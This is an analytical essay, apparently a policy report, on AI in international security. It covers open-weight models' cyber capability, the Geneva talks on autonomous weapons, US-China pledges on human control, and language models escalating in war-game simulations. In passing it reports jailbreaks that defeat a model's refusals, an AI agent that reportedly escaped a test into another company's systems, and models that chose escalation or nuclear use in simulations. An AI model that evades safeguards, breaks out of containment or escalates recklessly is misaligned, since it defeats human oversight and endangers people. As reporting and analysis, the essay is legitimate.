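AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model then, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare that with 157 for a closed model from March, 162 and 165 for two from April, and 171 for the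 leaders in October. They advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The two estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI counted back from October, but Zhipu had launched GLM-5.3 in August, only four to five months after the closed models it roughly matched. AISI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, and found that it performed about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same while the abilities available to everyone have grown.

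The cost of attempting an attack is also falling. AISI put the price of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could make 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

Safeguards do little to slow this spread. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it stands to gain from that comparison. But in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Stronger refusals would help only a little, because anyone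 with the weights can often train the refusals away.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber operations when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A lead of about half a year gives a software company time to search its own code for vulnerabilities, but it is far too short to negotiate a treaty. Limits on model weights would have to take effect before the weights are released.

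### A simple model of flaws and repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask who gains when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system contains 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability x, independently of the other. The attacker finds 100 · x flaws on average, and the defender has missed a share of 1 − x of those. The attacker can therefore use:

100 · x · (1 − x)

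At x = 0.1, when each side finds 10% of the 100 flaws, the attacker finds ten and the defender has found one of those, which leaves nine the attacker can use. At x = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and can use the 25 that the defender has missed. At x = 0.9, the attacker finds 90, but the defender has found 81 of them, which again leaves nine. Better tools therefore help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later help the defender, because few flaws are left that only the attacker knows.

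This result assumes that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and users have to install it. If this happens in time for only a share f of the flaws the defender finds, the attacker can use 100 · x · (1 − f · x) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find in time | If they repair 80% in time | If they repair half in time |
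|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| **0.5** | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| **0.9** | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |

In the right-hand column, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. At an 80 per cent repair rate, the attacker's position worsens once x passes about 0.63, but it remains better than it was at x = 0.1. Even if both sides found every flaw, defenders would have to repair about 91 per cent of them in time to leave attackers with fewer usable flaws than they had at x = 0.1. So who gains from better AI can depend on how quickly defenders repair flaws.

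Organisations repair some software much faster than others. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a study from about 2021 by a company that sells security software, found that organisations reached the same repair milestone in about 22 days for Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, because many organisations had not installed the update. The Kenna figures predate current AI models, which may have shortened the time needed to write a repair, but AI does less to speed up installation at a factory that can stop its machines for updates only twice a year.

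Repairs can also help attackers, since a published fix reveals where the flaw was. On 29 October 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded against six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The researchers ran the experiment offline and the model needed no human input, but they could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

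To include this effect in the model, suppose users install half the fixes in time, and attackers can exploit every flaw whose fix comes too late, including flaws they did not find themselves. The number of usable flaws then rises to 14 at x = 0.1, 50 at x = 0.5 and 54 at x = 0.9. Developers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but they cannot avoid the problem by keeping fixes secret for long, because users need them.

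### Whether AI will favour defenders in the long run

Lohn's 2025 survey collected arguments on both sides, and evidence since then has strengthened both. The case for defenders is that one repair can protect every user of a program, while each attacker has to find a way in. Developers can also use AI to find and fix some flaws in new code before releasing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence would gain decisively if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

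They add that attackers and defenders who search with similar AI models may find the same flaws. This would help the defender, because the attacker would seldom find a flaw that the defender had missed. Human searchers seem to have overlapped very little. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders rediscover only about 6 per cent of a stock of secret flaws within a year. If different AI models found mostly the same flaws in the same software, that would be better evidence that AI favours the defender than large totals such as Anthropic's 10,000.

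A head start also helps the defender. If the defender finds 90 per cent of flaws while the attacker still finds only half, and users install every repair in time, the attacker can use five flaws instead of 25. If users install only half the repairs in time, the attacker can use 27.5 instead of 37.5. Limited early releases such as the one for Mythos Preview are therefore useful, but much less so where repairs are slow. They also offer no protection against governments that have equally good models.

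The first argument against the defenders is that they may never run out of flaws to fix. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether flaws might be dense in the mathematical sense, in which case searching would never exhaust them. Programmers also add new flaws as they write new code, and with AI they write more of it. The 40-year-old flaws that Zhipu found suggest that defenders are at last clearing a very old stock, but they also show that software can remain in use for decades with serious flaws in it.

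Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) argues instead that an attacker needs only one successful path, while the defender has to account for all of them. But a path usually has several steps, and the defender can stop the attack at any of them. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in AISI's simulation, and a failed step ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time will complete the path in about 19 per cent of attempts, and one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time will complete it in about 72 per cent. Long paths have protected many networks from clumsy attackers, but they will offer less protection as models become more reliable. Defenders can restore some of that protection by detecting failed attempts, which carried no penalty in AISI's simulations.

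Attackers can also get in by deceiving people, and no software repair prevents that. If an employee gives a password to a convincing impostor, the attacker doesn't need any of the 100 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such deception out of their model.

The argument that AI helps defenders is convincing for software whose makers constantly search it for flaws and update it automatically, such as a major browser or phone operating system. It is weak for hospital equipment, old factory controls and small companies without security staff. AI will probably widen the security gap between these two groups, and much of the infrastructure that the UN norms are meant to protect belongs to the weaker group. Poorer countries have the most to lose, which helps to explain why so many governments at the UN put technical assistance ahead of new rules in their requests.

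Even a shift in the defenders' favour could be dangerous during a crisis. Ablon and Bogart found that the secret flaws in their sample stayed usable for almost seven years on average. If defenders' models start to find such flaws within months, a government with a stock of them may want to use them while they still work. A state whose missiles would not survive a first strike faces similar pressure.

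Misunderstanding could add to that pressure. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. An AI agent sent to spy on a power company might accidentally shut down a control system, and the victim would see only the blackout. A channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting incidents could help if each government had some reason to believe the other's explanation.

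Governments can also reduce the danger by reporting the flaws they find to software makers instead of keeping them for attacks. The US National Security Agency had known for years about the Windows flaw that NotPetya later exploited. The United States has published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose, but does not announce individual decisions. Since 2021 China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, which could let its intelligence services see them early. No inspector can prove that a government has disclosed everything it knows. Software makers can, however, count the flaws each government reports to them, which would provide some evidence of whether that government takes the 2015 norm on reporting seriously.

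## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States agreed on norms for cyber operations within a few years, but they have spent thirteen years arguing over whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons at all. The talks take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon they want to ban or restrict. It has five protocols, the latest from 2003. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

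### From discussion to draft

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply in full and that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

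The most important change came in 2023, when the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States could now discuss what rules might contain without assuming that the rules would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates began to argue over specific wording instead of principles. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that more than 70 did a year later.

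The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) relays a Washington Post account of the last day, when American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, rewrote the draft in a closed meeting faster than small delegations could follow. They removed requirements that weapons behave predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. Other delegations regretted the loss of traceability, which would have let investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something.

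### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the type of target in advance, such as "any incoming missile", or if it can be used without killing anyone.

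The September 2026 version added an important exclusion, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. It leaves out cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack decides both the specific target and the time. Two weapons show the effect:

| Weapon and setting | What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| **Air-defence gun, automatic** | A ship's crew switches the gun on, and it fires at any missile that approaches. | Yes |
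| **Air-defence gun, manual** | A sailor picks one missile and orders the gun to fire. | No |
| **Anti-personnel drone, searching** | The drone patrols a district and attacks anyone its software classifies as a soldier. | Yes |
| **Anti-personnel drone, guided** | A pilot marks one soldier on a screen, and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres. | No |

The definition therefore applies to a way of using a weapon, so the same gun or drone can fall inside or outside it depending on its setting. It excludes most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, because their pilots choose the target. It also excludes decision-support systems such as Maven, so the rules would not have applied to the Minab strike.

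Lawyers will probably argue most about the word "specific". An officer who sends a drone to destroy a particular tank has plainly chosen a specific target, but it is less clear whether an officer who orders drones to attack "the soldiers in that wood" at noon has chosen one.

### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

The December 2025 draft has two tiers. The first prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The second does not ban other autonomous weapons but asks states to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command. Users should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to disable itself. It should not be able to change its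 mission significantly without human intervention.

The air-defence gun meets these conditions easily. It fires at fast objects heading for the ship, over a few kilometres and usually for a few minutes, while the crew stands by to switch it off. The searching drone has the much harder task of telling soldiers from armed farmers, and fighting soldiers from those who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects. Whether it belongs in the prohibited tier depends on how well it can do this where an army uses it.

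The limits on area and duration prevent many of the mistaken attacks that a human operator would otherwise have to prevent. Suppose a commander releases several drones over 4 square kilometres for half an hour, and one civilian enters each square kilometre every hour. The drones will encounter two civilians on average. If they search 400 square kilometres for a day, they will encounter 9,600. If the software mistakes one civilian in a hundred for a soldier, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.02 on the first mission and 96 on the second, even though the software is the same. A cap of ten attacks would limit the second mission to at most ten wrongful attacks.

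This is why the phrase "human control" means little by itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the campaign group Article 36 called such phrases shorthand that states must turn into specific obligations. The final elements require control and human judgement, and they list appropriate limits on targets, duration and area. But they give no figures and don't say who decides what is appropriate. Turkey put on record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. A government could therefore accept the text and still send drones over 400 square kilometres for a day.

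### The November 2026 conference

The parties met from 16 November for the Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what would follow the experts' report. They had several proposals before them:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
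| **Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee on the issue** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **What the conference adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text then became weaker. By Thursday evening, opponents had placed alternatives beside every important word of the Peruvian proposal. Under the text on the screen at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly said that Moscow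 had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. They must also recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. This is partly justified, since the experts will for the first time write the instrument itself rather than a list of what it might contain. But they must reach consensus on both the text and the recommendation, and the parties must then agree as well, so the United States and Russia can each block the instrument at every stage.

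### What the governments want, and why

The United States prefers a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. In its working paper for the conference, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Yet a 2023 Pentagon directive contains several requirements like those that American diplomats helped to delete in September. President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days in June 2026, but the government had not published one by late September. The existing directive shows that the largest military power thought it could accept such requirements as its own policy.

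Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that the laws of war already apply in full and that there was no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how. Russia also called it counterproductive to discuss the subject anywhere but the CCW, where it has a veto.

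China's position has been less clear. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty. A 2022 Chinese working paper proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them as systems that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. Xi Jinping reached a separate understanding with Trump on human control of military AI in the same week as the Geneva conference.

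India wants the experts to keep talking and to compare how states apply the principles they have already agreed. It warned against stigmatising a technology with peaceful uses, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, and it does not want to have to follow rules that others do not.

The seven states that proposed a protocol argue that the disagreements are clear enough after ten years of discussion, and that only negotiation can settle them. Austria's delegate added that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way. The seven come from four continents, counting Oceania, but none is a leading maker of autonomous weapons.

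The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, wants a protocol that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or are designed or used to target people, and restricts the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. Software may recognise a tank by its shape, but it cannot tell from a farmhouse's roof who is inside. The protocol would still allow the air-defence gun but would ban the searching drone.

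The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline. It said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). It fears that states will deploy the weapons while diplomats are still defining them.

### How much support a treaty has

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. A year earlier, the General Assembly had asked only for a finished set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

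The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" without saying it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count published halfway through the conference, is a better measure. Jurist describes these 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker claim than the campaign's headline, since a government open to negotiating may still dislike the result. Even so, a clear majority of the states at the conference seem to have wanted to go further than it did.

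### Whether existing law is enough

The American and Russian argument is right about the worst weapons. A drone that cannot tell a soldier from a child is an indiscriminate weapon, and using one in a town is already unlawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons before they use them.

Existing law is much less help with a drone that usually works, such as one that correctly identifies soldiers 95 per cent of the time. One army might confine it to an empty stretch of front for twenty minutes and another might send it over a village for a day, and both could say they had taken feasible precautions. The law requires a result without specifying the limits on the drone that would achieve it. Reviews of new weapons do not solve this problem, because governments rarely publish them and many do not conduct them. A software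 update can also change a drone's behaviour after the review, and September's cuts removed language on reviewing modified weapons.

If the law were already clear, writing it into the final report should have been uncontroversial. Yet Brazil complained that the report failed even to acknowledge the existing ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited.

A reasonable objection is that a careless restatement can change the law. Some governments did not regard terms such as "predictable" as settled legal language. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch said on 3 September that some delegations had rejected "shall" in one paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked turning a binding duty into advice. The chair deleted the paragraph. These problems are reasons for better drafting, and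 arguably for a binding text, in which "shall" would cause no difficulty. They do not explain why states should have no common answer on how far, how long and against whom a weapon may search for targets by itself.

New rules would not fix every weakness. When a government refuses to publish an inquiry, a more precise rule gives its critics a better argument but does not make the inquiry public.

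### The blinding-laser ban and the landmine treaty

Supporters of a protocol often cite the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995 the parties agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army was known to have used one in war by then, but a Chinese company had offered one for sale earlier that year. The United States had its own laser programmes but changed its policy shortly before the agreement. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia, China and India.

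The ban on blinding lasers was narrow. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can injure eyes by accident. They gave up only a weapon that added little to what a rifle could do, and that would have blinded their own soldiers if the enemy had copied it. Autonomy is far more useful. It lets a drone keep attacking when jammers cut its radio link, and armies already depend on air-defence guns that fire automatically. The precedent is therefore a better argument for banning one repugnant use, such as machines that hunt people, than for limiting autonomy in general.

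Governments went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel ones. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, which no opponent could veto. They finished it within a year, and 122 states signed in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China and India never did. The members have together destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines.

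The treaty also influenced some states that never joined it. The United States, which had already stopped exporting these mines, used almost none for decades. But Russia has laid huge numbers of them across Ukraine. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A humanitarian ban can thus change what most states consider normal, but states that feel threatened may abandon it when a powerful neighbour has never accepted it.

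### A treaty without the major powers

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could do so at a conference of willing states, as with landmines, or through the General Assembly, which votes by majority.

Singapore's delegate argued against this in September, saying that a binding treaty might be the gold standard but would hardly be effective if the states that build and use these weapons stayed out. Japan has similar reasons to be cautious, since a treaty that bound Japan but not Russia, China or North Korea would leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned that a second forum could deepen the divisions.

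The effects of such a treaty would be slow and indirect. Members would stop buying the banned weapons, which would shrink the market for exporters. Members that fight alongside American forces would have to say which weapons they would not help to use, as many American allies had to do over landmines. Courts and journalists would have an agreed definition against which to judge non-members as well as members. But the treaty would not have stopped either army in Ukraine, and it would not cut off Russia's supply of American commercial electronics.

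How much a treaty outside the CCW achieves depends on who joins. Austria and Panama would give up little by joining. France and Germany make advanced weapons, and if they joined, the treaty would affect what European companies develop and sell. In September France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but also that it would accept whatever could win consensus, which suggests that it would not readily join such a treaty.

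A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could work as the landmine treaty did, because states that don't join might still come to find such weapons embarrassing. Limits on the area and duration of an autonomous weapon's operation are less suited to that approach, because everyone would keep using the weapons and the limits' value depends on the most active armies adjusting to them.

### Checking a software setting

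None of this helps much if nobody can tell whether a state complies. The searching drone and the guided drone in the table may be physically identical. An inspector who visited a base in peacetime could confirm that every drone was set to wait for a pilot, but the army could change the setting on the first day of a war. Letting inspectors read the code would expose military secrets without giving lasting assurance.

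The more promising way to find proof is therefore to examine what weapons did once a state has used them, rather than to inspect them in peacetime.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann set out one method of checking compliance in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each weapon or control station keeps a record of every attack, including what the operator saw, who chose the target and when. Soon afterwards, the state uses a cryptographic hash function to turn the record into a short string of characters, which it deposits with an outside body. The string reveals nothing about the record, but changing even one digit would produce a different string. If another state later disputes an attack, investigators can ask for that one record and check that it matches. The other records stay secret, which avoids much of the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe.

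This method exposes later tampering, but investigators would need other evidence to catch a record that was false from the start. If a record shows a pilot choosing a target by radio at 14:03, the other side's receivers should have picked up a signal. If the other side was jamming the drone's link at that time, the drone could not have received the command. Wreckage can also help, because a recovered memory chip may show which software a drone was running. Ukrainian forces learned what they know about Russia's V2U drone from intercepted examples.

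Simple arithmetic can also expose a false claim. Suppose 600 drones hit 600 different targets in ten minutes, and the attacker says a person spent two minutes choosing each one. That would have taken 120 operators. If intelligence shows the unit had only 20 operators, they had at most 20 seconds per target, or the drones selected targets without human input.

Limits on area, time and type of target are easier to check than autonomy itself. If a state has declared that its drones will search only a certain valley, a crater 40 kilometres away is evidence of a violation or a malfunction. So is an attack on a group of people by a drone that the state had restricted to attacking vehicles. These checks do not require access to the code, but they do require states to declare their limits, at least to a neutral body or after the fact, and an army will not want to tell an enemy in advance where its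 drones will search.

All of these checks work better against repeated violations than against a single decisive attack, and a state can always refuse to open its records. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors either, and its parties rely on the expectation that blinded soldiers would be hard to hide. For autonomous weapons, the closest equivalent is the record of how each attack happened. The traceability requirement would have given investigators a basis for demanding that record, and the experts could restore the requirement when they reconvene on 1 March 2027.

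## American-Chinese understandings on human control of military AI

The United States and China can make agreements without the consent of the CCW's 126 other parties, and since 2024 they have reached several understandings on AI. None is legally binding, and the most far-reaching is known only from the account of the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

### From Geneva to Lima

At their San Francisco summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and parted without a joint statement or a date for another meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this outcome to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

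The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, whereas China saw them as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, like earlier climate talks. In Geneva the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology.

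Diplomats had more success in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That single sentence took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words, so neither can easily deny having made it.

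The sentence covers only the final decision. AI could still detect a launch, judge whether it was an attack and rank the possible responses before a president saw any of them. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader pledge to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would include the warning a president receives. China has not accepted that wording.

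### The September 2026 agreement

During Trump's second term, the American and Chinese governments did not hold official talks devoted to AI until well into the second year (Chen (2026), *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Zhu (2026), *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). By then, trade negotiators had taken over the subject from diplomats. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this practical because the trade teams already met often.

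Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September. CCTV News (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry called it a first dialogue on AI within the trade talks. Bessent wanted a hotline for AI safety incidents and a shared view of the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and non-state attackers (the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, 2026). In a recent example of a runaway agent, an OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

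Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two governments' texts side by side, which differ only slightly. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing used "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026".

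Neither text defines an incident, so if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, each government would have to decide for itself whether to use the channel. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

China's foreign ministry said that the two sides would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November 2025, Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart had already agreed to set up military channels.

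### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes what Bessent told CNBC the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also put it more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

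A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version but not the second. An offensive in which a general gives one order and drones then choose their own targets for a week might also break only the first, since a human launched it. The Minab strike would satisfy both versions, because a person apparently approved it.

China's account differs from both. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention military decisions. Xinhua presents the appeal as Xi's own, although it states elsewhere in the article what the two sides agreed.

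| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. | The same |
| **Washington, September 2026** | A dialogue on "SI", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | The same for "AI", with the next exchange in November. Xi's government added that AI must stay under human control. |
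| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | No major military operation without a human involved (Bessent) | AI should always remain under human control (Xi). Nothing on military operations |

The claim that Xi accepted a rule for military operations rests only on the account of Bessent, who runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon. His account may well be accurate, since leaders often agree aloud on things that neither side writes down, and Chinese officials have endorsed human control in general for years. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

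It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Neither his CNBC remarks nor Xinhua's article mentions a separate session. A caption in a 24 November commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The governments could say that the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange, but such a conversation would hardly amount to an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

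### Why human control matters in a crisis

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from China or Russia to the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. In that time officers must detect it, decide whether the warning is real and reach the president. AI could speed up the first two steps, which would make a crisis safer if it gave the president more time to decide. But a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground might use the time saved to fire sooner, and a rival that expected this would want to be faster still.

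Missile warnings can be false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles approaching from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because ground radar had not confirmed the launch and he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning.

A simple calculation supports Petrov's caution. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given month is one in 1,000, and the warning system detects every attack but raises a false alarm in one month out of 100. Over 100,000 months it would give 100 true warnings and about 999 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be right. If a second system with the same error rate but different sensors also reported an attack, the chance that the attack was real would rise to about 91 per cent. Waiting for the second system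 takes time, but checking the same data again is no substitute, as at Minab.

For the same reason, having a human at the end of the chain is not enough. Petrov made a difference because he had a few minutes, a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first.

Governments also use military moves to communicate. A warship that turns back signals restraint only if the rival believes someone ordered it to turn. If software might have been steering, the rival cannot tell a change of policy from a malfunction. The same doubt would arise if an unmanned boat rammed a coastguard ship near Taiwan.

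Automation has some strategic appeal because it can make a threat more believable. An enemy may hope that a frightened president will not retaliate, but it cannot expect fear to stop a machine. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility in this way. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. But a retaliation system that no one can stop would also respond to a false alarm.

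### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

The Lima commitment allows AI to advise on nuclear weapons, so it matters what advice models would give. Several researchers have tested this by having language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries.

In an early experiment published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a model control eight fictional countries for fourteen simulated days, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some tendency to escalate, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Later that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and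 their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Kenneth Payne, who teaches at King's College London, designed a longer game for three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. The crises ranged from a test of an alliance to a threat to a regime's survival.

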